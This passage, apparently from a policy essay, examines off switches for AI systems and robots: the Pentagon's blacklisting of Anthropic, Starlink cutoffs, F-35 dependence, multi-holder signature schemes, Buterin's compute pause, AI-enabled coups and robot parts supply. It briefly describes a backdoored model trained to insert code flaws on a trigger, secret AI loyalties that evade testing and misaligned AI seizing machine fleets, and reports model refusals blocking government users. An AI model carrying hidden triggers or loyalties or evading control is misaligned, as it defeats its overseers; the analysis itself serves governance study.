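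American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

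According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department had said it did not want to do either thing. The dispute was therefore more about who should decide than about any planned operation. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

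Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. It nevertheless gave itself six months to phase out Claude.

In a court filing on 17 March, the department argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during a military operation if it believed its red lines were being crossed. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations and wrote the memo assessing the risk, later said that in December Anthropic's executives had offered to consider exceptions to a red line, but that the department would have had to call them in real time to ask for one. If his account is right, the company was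 proposing to decide case by case whether to permit an exception.

Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, describes how the government receives and runs a model. Anthropic gives the model to the department or a contractor, and the government tests it before use. The model then runs on closed government systems, where Anthropic cannot see users' questions, change the model or turn it off. The model does not change on its own, and any new version is a complete replacement that the government also tests. The company added that it had offered a contract term stating that it had no veto over operations.

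The department produced no evidence to the contrary, and within a week it had changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael warned in a statement that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. In his next statement, on 24 March, he dropped this warning and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the department's lawyers were telling the California court that the department was worried Anthropic might deliver a poisoned replacement, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

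### The best case for each side

The argument for the Pentagon's side holds even if there is no kill switch. An officer who builds a plan around an AI model needs to know that the model will work as planned. Nobody can list everything a model will refuse to do by reading the numbers that make it up, and testers find only the problems they think to test for. Anthropic's own research supports this worry. In an experiment published in 2024, its researchers trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A supplier could in principle hide an off switch in a model the same way, and like the code in the Polish trains, it would need no radio link.

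Another argument concerns democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws about autonomous weapons, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If one supplier may refuse a lawful use, others may too, and whoever makes the best model could end up deciding which options a government has.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that it stated its restrictions openly. A company planning sabotage would have signed the contract quietly and stayed in the supply chain. The department also behaved as though it didn't believe its own warning. It kept Claude in use, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic never disputed that the department could buy from someone else if it disliked the terms.

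Amodei had warned in January about "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for hard limits on what democracies do with AI. The company's position has another advantage if commanders or a president are the danger, because a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance is an obstacle outside the chain of command. Automation removes many other such obstacles. But the refusal protects the public only if the government cannot get the same service elsewhere, and the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within days.

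### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found no basis for suspecting the company of planning sabotage. Many of the department's software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, Anthropic stood out because it had questioned the department and criticised it in public. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting.

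A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges upheld the designation made under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. Katsas wrote that the company admits it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court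 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He concluded that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance that risk against the others (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had criticised Hegseth's decision and Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box".

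The majority's evidence seems weaker in light of the California record. The refusals that the department repeatedly cited there occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national-security agencies. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the operation abroad, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. These incidents show that a supplier's restrictions can hinder its customers, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

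The two courts disagree partly because the laws before them are worded differently. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person", so it might cover a company that nobody could call an adversary, and it adds the broader phrase "or otherwise manipulate". The wording doesn't explain their disagreement about the Constitution. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin also found that the company should have had a hearing first, but Katsas considered prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards enough.

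In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. The Senate report on the law discussed a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

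Together the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work but free to sell to other agencies, and to contractors for non-defence work. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

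Anthropic's denial that it has a kill switch covers only models that run on the government's own systems. The company can turn off the models it runs for customers over the internet, and in June 2026 the government made it do so. Officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including some of its own staff, from its two most capable models. According to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling both models for every customer. Krikorian complains that no rules existed for how anyone could switch off such a model.

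The same could happen with robots. If a manufacturer holds the switch, so does any government that can give the manufacturer orders. An order to stop some of the machines may stop all of them if the manufacturer has no quick way to tell them apart.

### Starlink over Ukraine

Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX can certainly cut off an army in the middle of an operation. Ukrainian forces use its Starlink satellite internet service to fly drones, share video and aim artillery.

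In July 2025 Reuters reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022, while Ukraine was counterattacking in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their links, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled as a result. Ukraine took both Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

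SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had written earlier in 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. The evidence for a deliberate order comes from anonymous insiders, but the outages are better established. The Financial Times reported in October 2022 that Ukrainian troops were losing their connections as they advanced, in some cases with "catastrophic" results. One explanation at the time was that the outages were accidental, because SpaceX blocked service in Russian-held territory and its map may have lagged behind the front line.

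People often confuse this with an episode near Crimea, also in 2022, when Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage for an attack by explosive sea drones. His biographer Walter Isaacson first described the refusal as a shutdown and later corrected the account. The difference matters when judging Musk's conduct, but either way the drone's crew is left without a link.

In 2026 the switch helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been smuggling in Starlink terminals and by January were mounting them on attack drones, which let operators steer the drones far behind the front despite jamming. SpaceX first cut off terminals that moved faster than about 75 kilometres an hour. In early February it restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on a list approved by the Ukrainian government, so Ukraine decided which terminals could work on its territory and SpaceX enforced the decision.

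Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russian command had broken down in places and that assaults had halted in many areas. Between 11 and 15 February Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres, its fastest advance since 2023, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The institute thought Ukrainian troops were probably exploiting the Starlink block. Russia was also slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many of its soldiers relied on, so the block may not have been the only cause of the advance.

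Many Ukrainian units used terminals that volunteers had bought for them, and Beskrestnov acknowledged that those not registered in time also lost service. The list did not protect Ukraine from the Starshield restrictions that disrupted its interceptors in November. Ukraine could choose who was on the list, but it could not make SpaceX keep providing its services on the same terms.

### The F-35 without a kill switch

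In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week. President Trump was also talking about taking over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military electronics, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, though he offered no proof.

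The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the claim. Nobody has since produced evidence of a kill switch. An air force can launch an F-35 and fire its weapons without asking Washington.

Foreign operators would have trouble using the F-35 for long without American support. They draw on a shared pool of spare parts that the United States manages, and rely on American software to plan maintenance and order parts. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe enemy radars and missiles so that it can recognise them. Specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produce most of these files, some of them in laboratories that allied countries pay for. Without updates the jet still flies, but it gradually becomes worse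 at spotting new threats.

Some invented numbers show how slowly a cut in parts takes effect. Suppose that a country has 40 jets and each flies 200 hours a year. The scarcest part lasts 1,000 hours on average, so each year a fifth of the jets need a new one. If there are no spares and mechanics keep the rest flying with parts from grounded aircraft, the number of usable jets after $t$ years is

$$N = 40\,e^{-0.2t}.$$

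About 33 jets are left after one year and 20 after three and a half. In a war, with four times as much flying, the fleet would halve in about ten months. A stock of spares would delay the decline. A supplier that cuts off parts therefore disables the fleet over months or years, which is far too slow to stop a coup or recover a captured jet but fast enough to worry a defence minister.

Real fleets have less margin than this. GAO found in 2023 that American F-35s were ready for a mission only about 55 per cent of the time, partly for lack of parts, even though they could draw on the whole supply system. However, after Washington cut off parts for the 79 F-14 fighters Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution, Iran kept some of them flying for more than forty years by stripping other aircraft, smuggling parts and learning to make its own. That would be harder with the F-35, which relies much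 more on software.

Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in 2025 that he regretted helping to choose the F-35, because he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons. Canada began a review of its order, and Spain ruled out buying the jet. Yet in October 2025 Denmark announced it would buy 16 more F-35s. Israel had long before negotiated terms that let it install its own electronic warfare equipment and do more of its own maintenance.

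### Whether armed forces will accept someone else's switch

Armed forces seem to object much more to a disable switch openly held by someone else than to dependence on a supplier that could have a similar effect by withholding parts. Denmark bought more F-35s during a dispute with the United States, which supplies their parts. The Pentagon, which assures its allies that such dependence is harmless, expelled a supplier over two contract terms that the supplier had no technical means to enforce. Pride may be part of the reason, but a customer also has months to work around a cutoff in parts and no time to work around a stop command.

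Bargaining power also affects who holds the switch. Ukraine kept using Starlink after the outages of 2022 because it had nothing comparable. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, and Ukraine kept using those too. America's allies accepted American locks on the nuclear weapons stationed on their soil because the weapons remained American and the alternative was not to have them. A country that receives weapons as a gift, or has no other supplier, will probably accept an off switch along with them, but one that pays full price can buy something else, as Spain did.

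These few cases overrepresent disputes, because a switch that never causes one rarely makes the news. Some buyers may have secretly accepted a switch. Still, a major military is unlikely to accept a requirement that lets its supplier or a foreign government stop its drones at will. A licence issued by the army's own government is more realistic, especially if the supplier cannot block renewals. It would protect against the use of captured drones, but it would help against a coup only if the people issuing the licences were willing to refuse their own commanders.

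## Dividing control of the switch among several holders

Officials who owe their jobs to a commander are unlikely to refuse that commander a licence. One remedy is to share the switch with people the commander did not appoint. In k-of-n signing, n holders each have a key, and a machine accepts an order only if at least k of them, the quorum, have signed it. A 2-of-3 switch has three holders and needs signatures from any two.

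### How several holders sign one order

The simplest method is to store every holder's public key in the robot and have it count the valid signatures. The robot then has a record of who signed, which matters if a court later has to establish who stopped a hospital's machines. But replacing a holder means updating every robot.

The maker can avoid those updates by splitting one private key into shares. In the toy RSA example, the private key was 7, and the signature for a message with the fingerprint 5 was 14. Suppose one holder has the number 3 and another has 4, which add up to 7. Each raises the fingerprint to the power of its own share, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

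$$5^3 = 125, \text{ which leaves } 26, \qquad 5^4 = 625, \text{ which leaves } 31.$$

Multiplying the two results, and again keeping the remainder, gives the signature:

$$26 \times 31 = 806, \quad \text{which leaves } 14.$$

The robot checks the holders' combined signature like any other, and the holders never have to assemble the whole key in one place, where a thief could copy it. For a 2-of-3 switch, the maker splits the key in three different ways, one for each pair of holders. New holders can receive new shares without any change to the robots, provided the old holders destroy theirs. But the signature does not show which holders signed, and whoever split the key may have kept a copy.

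### What a quorum does to wrongful and failed stops

Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning that a bribe, a threat or a hacker gets it to sign an order it should refuse. Suppose each also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when a genuine order needs its signature and, for now, that each holder fails independently of the others. These figures are invented.

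With a single holder, a stop command has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful stop and a 5 per cent chance of a failed one. With a 2-of-3 switch, a wrongful stop takes at least two corrupt holders. The chance of exactly two, plus the chance of all three, is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. A failed stop takes at least two unavailable holders, so its chance is the same. If all three must sign, a wrongful stop takes three corrupt holders, which happens about 0.01 per cent of the time. But one unavailable holder is then enough to block a genuine order, and the chance of that is

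$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%.$$

Under an expiring licence, the holders sign to keep the machines running rather than to stop them. If all three must sign every renewal, any one of them can stop all the machines by not signing.

| Signatures needed | Stop command: wrongful stop | Stop command: failed stop | Licence: wrongful stop | Licence: failed stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
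| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A designer who chose 3-of-3 for stop commands to make misuse rare would therefore need a 1-of-3 licence for the same protection. A 3-of-3 licence would make wrongful stops more than a thousand times as likely.

These figures leave out corrupt holders who refuse to sign when they should. If each holder independently fails to sign 10 per cent of the time, for whatever reason, a 2-of-3 stop command fails 2.8 per cent of the time and a 3-of-3 command 27 per cent. Such refusals matter most in a coup, because the plotters want their robots to keep running and will corrupt holders to prevent them from signing.

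### When one attacker can reach every holder

Dividing a key among several holders gives little protection if the same trick works on all of them. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to sign to move the money. The thieves tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer and the thieves did not need to steal their keys.

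An attacker could similarly deceive the holders of an off switch. If all three learn of hijackings from the same monitoring centre, an attacker who controls the centre can report a hijacking that never happened, and all three will sign the shutdown command in good faith.

Suppose that, on top of the separate 5 per cent risks, there is a 1 per cent chance that one attacker reaches all the holders at once. The chance of a wrongful stop with a 3-of-3 switch rises from 0.0125 per cent to about 1 per cent, roughly eighty times as high. The chance is 1.1 per cent for a 3-of-5 switch and 1.7 per cent for a 2-of-3 switch, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 1 per cent. Money for a fourth holder would be better spent on giving the first three different equipment, software and sources of information. The holders can also be linked politically, since three agencies with separate computers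 are still a single target if the same minister can dismiss all their heads.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

The best-known proposal for sharing an off switch internationally comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin (2025) asks in *d/acc* what regulation he would support if AI were very dangerous and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were perhaps five years away. The title stands for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people. His first choice is to make people legally liable for harm that AI does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

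Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each provided a signature every week. This is a 3-of-3 expiring licence, so any of the three could stop the machines by declining to sign. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to it.

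The signatures would be the same for every device, so anyone who received them for one data centre could pass them on to all the others. This would make it hard for the bodies to stop a rival's machines while keeping an ally's running. The bodies might still give the signatures privately to an ally who kept them secret. To prevent this, the chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

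Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule largely because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from any safety law. A signature that works on every chip leaves no room for such an exemption. The licensing scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is selective by design: a regulator or treaty body could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a forbidden country or had links to a banned user. That would help against smugglers, but Buterin doesn't want anyone to have the power to choose which chips to disable.

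A universal signature also makes the keys easier to protect. Each of Buterin's three bodies would sign only once a week, so staff could do it manually on an offline computer, whereas individual licences for a large fleet take thousands of signatures a day.

Missed signings are a serious weakness. If each body were unavailable in 5 per cent of weeks, the world's AI hardware would stop in about seven weeks a year. To keep the chance of a wrongful stop below 1 per cent a year, each body could miss no more than about one signing in 15,600. Signing several days early would help, but a lawsuit or a funding crisis could delay a body for longer than that.

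Public signatures would also have to carry the week number instead of each machine's nonce, so the chip would need a clock that kept running with the power off. Without one, somebody could leave spare chips switched off for a year, collect the 52 sets of signatures published that year, and use them one after another during a pause.

Buterin's proposal is for data centres, and its all-or-nothing design would work badly for weapons in wartime. To stop an invader's drones, the signers would have to stop the defender's too, which would favour whichever side had more soldiers and artillery. An invader who expected the pause could prepare for it. The signers also could not disable a captured drone on its own, so the scheme would not help with the problem that led Zittrain to propose off switches for weapons.

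When Buterin proposed the idea, one critic replied that such a pause was naive without military enforcement, and that enforcement was clearly not going to happen. According to a report by the news service PANews, relayed by Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the pause would be hard but thought it less hard than other kinds. He reasoned that governments would make the critical decisions before the danger arrived, so a country that wanted to defect would have to make new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

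That answer works well for advanced AI chips, which few factories can make, but poorly for small drones. If a country built drones at the rate Ukraine planned for 2026 and left the check out, it would have nearly 600,000 unlocked ones within a month. Even for chips, *d/acc* presents the pause as a stopgap, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin's view of when to slow down seems to have shifted since. In December 2025 he answered Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres by saying that policymakers should build a pause button for later instead of slowing AI now (Stocktwits, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*). By November 2026 he was backing a slowdown in the race to build data centres (Francis 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*).

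In his most recent essays, Vitalik Buterin attacks a plan in which one safety-minded company gains a decisive lead, has its rivals halted worldwide and shares the benefits afterwards. He wants cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight instead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also suggests splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) between sites in different jurisdictions. If no site had a copy of another's part, any jurisdiction could stop the model by withdrawing its own part, just as any holder can block a licence that all must sign. A drone would need a constant link to every site to use such a model.

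### When soldiers can no longer refuse

Within a country, the main reason to share control of the switch is the danger of a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, an attempt to seize power fails. AI that can do their jobs removes this limit. The paper's main concern is the armed forces, where robots could replace soldiers and obey a single person.

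Reluctant soldiers can affect whether an order succeeds, as they did in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them voted to end it. The Constitutional Court later attributed the vote partly to citizens' resistance and to the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Robots sent to seal the building would have followed their orders without this reluctance unless somebody had designed them to do otherwise.

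Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could insist that military AI put the leader's commands above the law. Someone who helps build the AI could give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

A shared switch helps most with the first route. It works against a secret loyalty only if the check sits below the disloyal software, and it works against a group with superior hackers only if they cannot break into the holders' computers. Davidson and colleagues also point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A switch that covers 95 per cent of an army's robots may therefore be useless if the plotters have the other 5 per cent.

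### Whether a shared switch restores the check

The switch would restore only part of the protection that came from needing soldiers' consent. Plotters who rely on 10,000 soldiers depend on thousands of separate decisions, but with a 2-of-3 licence they need to win over only two holders. They would also know who the holders are and could arrest them first. Soldiers can see what they are doing and refuse a single order, such as firing on a crowd, while a holder in a distant office may have to choose between stopping a whole unit and stopping nothing.

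The effect of arresting key holders depends on the type of switch. If stopping the robots takes a command signed by two of three holders, plotters can keep them running by locking up two holders. If the robots instead need a licence that two of the three holders must renew, the same arrests stop the robots once the licence expires, so the plotters have to seize the holders' keys or force them to sign.

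A licence may still be slow to disable the robots, since a 48-hour licence keeps working for a day or two after the holders refuse to renew it. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey was over in little more than a night, and the 1991 Soviet attempt lasted three days. A 48-hour licence would not interrupt the first night of a coup, but would make power hard for the plotters to keep.

Plotters could also use the switch themselves, because anyone who controls a quorum for stop commands can disable the loyal units' robots and leave their own running. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule would help here, even though it suits a foreign war badly. If one licence covered every robot in the army, plotters could not turn off the loyal units' robots without turning off their own. If they did so, the outcome would again depend on people, but the country would be exposed to foreign attack while the robots were off.

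The plotters could remove the checks from their own robots beforehand. Doing this to thousands of machines takes mechanics and time, so someone may notice. It would also leave the plotters with no way to stop the AI that runs those robots if it turned against them.

A shared licence therefore seems better than no switch, because without a switch the leaders of an automated army may not need anyone's consent. A shared stop command alone is harder to justify. Loyal forces cannot use it once enough holders are under arrest, and plotters who capture a quorum can use it to disarm their opponents.

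### Courts, legislatures and military commands

A court could hold one of the keys. Judges with secure terms are hard for a president to dismiss, and many courts keep a judge on call at night for urgent warrants. Courts normally depend on officials to obey their rulings, but a court with a key could let a licence expire by refusing to sign it. However, judges have no intelligence service of their own, and they may be reluctant to disable an army after only an hour's reading.

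A majority of a legislature is harder to bribe or threaten than a few judges, and voters can remove legislators. South Korea's lawmakers showed that a legislature can act within hours. But a legislature can't vote on renewals every day, so it would have to entrust its key to a few members and lose much of the protection its size provides. If the president's party has the majority, the key restrains the president only when a member of the opposition holds it.

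Separate military commands, such as the army and the air force, are the least likely holders to let a licence lapse by mistake, because they have staff on duty all night and know what the machines are doing. They are also the least independent, since they answer to the same commander-in-chief. A national guard that answers to regional governors would be more independent, though an American president can take command of such units.

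One workable arrangement might be a licence that requires signatures from three of five holders: a senior court, the leader of the main governing party, the leader of the main opposition party, a military command and an independent auditor. A president who controls the command and the governing party has two signatures and still needs one from another holder. Replacing the auditor with a second command under the president's control would supply the third, so the switch would no longer protect anyone from the president.

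The army would likely object that three frightened or bribed civilians could disarm it during an invasion. Longer licences for units facing a foreign enemy would reduce that danger. Licences might last 14 days for robots on the border and 48 hours for those near the capital, with the border licences valid only in that region so that nobody could use those robots elsewhere in the country. The regional limit works only if the robots can determine their location correctly, and an enemy who fakes satellite signals can prevent that. Each holder would also need a deputy in another city, in case the capital came under attack.

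### Why rival states will not sign for each other

The strongest objection to international control is that no state will give a rival a veto over its weapons. If American drones needed a licence signed by China to keep flying, China could ground them on the first day of a war, but without that requirement the arrangement would give China no protection.

Buterin proposes limiting everyone equally. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead suggests that the United States win the race and then essentially force China to accept limits. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls this risky because it could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. Equal limits are easier to imagine for data centres than for weapons, since a country with few soldiers loses more when every country's drones stop.

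Allies have shared control before. The Thor nuclear missiles that the United States stationed in Britain between 1958 and 1963 could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. The two governments expected to fight on the same side, and both were content to let either one veto a nuclear launch. An army that uses drones every day would find such a veto much harder to accept.

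A state can also divide its switch among domestic holders and give foreigners no key. This would protect it against its own plotters and, to some extent, against a misaligned AI, whatever its rivals did. Its rivals would have little reason to feel safer, because the domestic holders might all support a war.

For rivals, a stop command that needs both signatures is more promising than a licence. The machines keep running by default, so neither state can disarm the other alone. Both would sign only if they feared the machines more than each other, for example because a misaligned AI had taken over fleets on both sides. If each state is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, the figure used earlier, at least one would be unavailable nearly 10 per cent of the time, and suspicion would cause further delay. Each state would also have to build weapons that obey an order its enemy had helped to sign,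 and few generals would agree to that without proof that the enemy's weapons would stop too.

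## Controlling the motors, batteries and chips of robots

Controls on parts can limit even robots built without an off switch, but only if the builder needs a part that is hard to get elsewhere. Most of the parts in a humanoid robot are also used in cars, phones or factory machines.

### The parts of a humanoid

A typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more actuators, a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, several computers, two to four depth cameras, and force sensors in its main joints, according to *Physical AI*, a Georgetown University guide for policymakers (VerWey, 2026).

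| Part | Main suppliers | Other big users | Soonest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China | Electric cars, wind turbines, loudspeakers | Years for new factories; weaker magnets now |
| Motors and gearing | China, Japan, Europe | Factory robots, machine tools | Months to a few years |
| Batteries | China, South Korea, Japan | Electric cars, power tools | Almost immediately |
| On-board computers | American designs, made in Taiwan | Cars, drones, factory machines | Now, if a weaker chip will do |
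| Sensors | China for lidar, Japan for camera chips | Phones, cars | Now for cameras; longer for touch sensors |

**Motors and gearing** are the main parts of a robot's actuators, which make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's hardware, according to an estimate by the research firm Gavekal Technologies in Nikkei Asia. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, and gears trade speed for torque. With a 50-to-1 gearbox, a motor that makes 2,000 turns a minute with a torque of 2 newton-metres can turn a knee at 40 turns a minute with nearly 100 newton-metres.

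Japanese companies have long led in precision gears. One of them, Nabtesco, says it has about 60 per cent of the world market for joint gears in medium and large industrial robots. Chinese makers now compete with them.

Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, in which threaded rollers around a central shaft convert a motor's spin into straight-line motion. VerWey cites financial analysts who found that these screws are among the few humanoid parts that nobody can yet mass-produce. Restricting the screws would mainly hinder makers such as Tesla, whose Optimus robot uses them, because Unitree's humanoids walk on rotary joints with ordinary gears.

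**Magnets** are a small part of the actuator's cost but harder to replace. The strongest kind, an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, gives a motor its magnetic field without current, so the motor can be small and light. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that in 2024 China made 94 per cent of the world's sintered permanent magnets, a group that includes these. Makers often add dysprosium or terbium, rare metals that keep a magnet from weakening when it gets hot, and China refines nearly all of both.

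Building a new supply of rare-earth magnets takes years. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to finance a second magnet factory for the American company MP Materials. The company expected to start up the factory in 2028, bringing its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. A robot builder who couldn't wait could use ferrite magnets, which many countries make from cheap iron oxide, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The motors would have to be heavier, which would matter less in a robot on wheels than in one that has to lift its own legs.

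**Batteries** are cheap and easy to find. China makes more than three quarters of the world's batteries, according to the IEA, but South Korean and Japanese companies also make suitable cells. At the end of 2025, BloombergNEF put the average price of a battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 3-kilowatt-hour pack would cost $324, less than 2 per cent of the total for a robot with $20,000 of parts. Small packs with unusual shapes cost more.

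The United States has more influence over **on-board computers** than over any other part. NVIDIA's most powerful module for humanoids went on sale in 2025 at about $3,000 each in bulk, or 15 per cent of the same $20,000. However, VerWey finds that ordinary commercial chips are more than powerful enough for most current robots. Chinese companies such as Horizon Robotics sell alternatives, and if a robot has a good connection, its planning can run in a data centre, so it needs only a modest on-board chip for balance. Withholding the best chips would therefore make robots less capable but might not reduce their number.

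**Sensors** come largely from the phone and car industries. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is mostly Chinese, but a robot can find its way with cameras alone. VerWey's analysts also count touch sensors and force sensors that measure in six directions among the parts hard to mass-produce. A robot without them can still walk and carry boxes but will be clumsy with its hands.

Small companies have more trouble getting parts than this suggests. Michael Perry of Persona AI, a humanoid start-up in Houston, told Nikkei Asia that suppliers of actuators, ball screws and batteries were already struggling to meet demand. VerWey notes that robot makers share few standard parts, and a start-up that orders a few hundred custom parts has to wait behind bigger customers. A government could exploit this scarcity for a year or two, but the shortage would ease as orders grew and suppliers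 built more machines.

Gavekal also found that China supplies most motor controllers, so a scheme that put licence checks in the controllers would need either the cooperation of Chinese factories or new suppliers.

### Robots from 1 per cent of the world's electric cars

Anyone who wanted more robots than a cap allowed could divert parts from another industry. The IEA counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. Electric vehicles of all kinds used more than 950 gigawatt-hours of batteries that year, and cars accounted for over 85 per cent of that, or about 800 gigawatt-hours. One per cent of the cars' share is 8 gigawatt-hours, which is 8 million kilowatt-hours. With VerWey's range of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours for each robot, that gives

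$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000}{4} = 2 \text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{8{,}000{,}000}{2} = 4 \text{ million humanoids}.$$

The magnet figures are rougher. An electric car's drive motor typically contains 1 to 2 kilograms of neodymium magnets. No official body publishes a figure for humanoids, but market analysts' estimates for a full-sized one are mostly between 2 and 4 kilograms. Taking the middle of both ranges, 1 per cent of the cars, or 170,000, would yield

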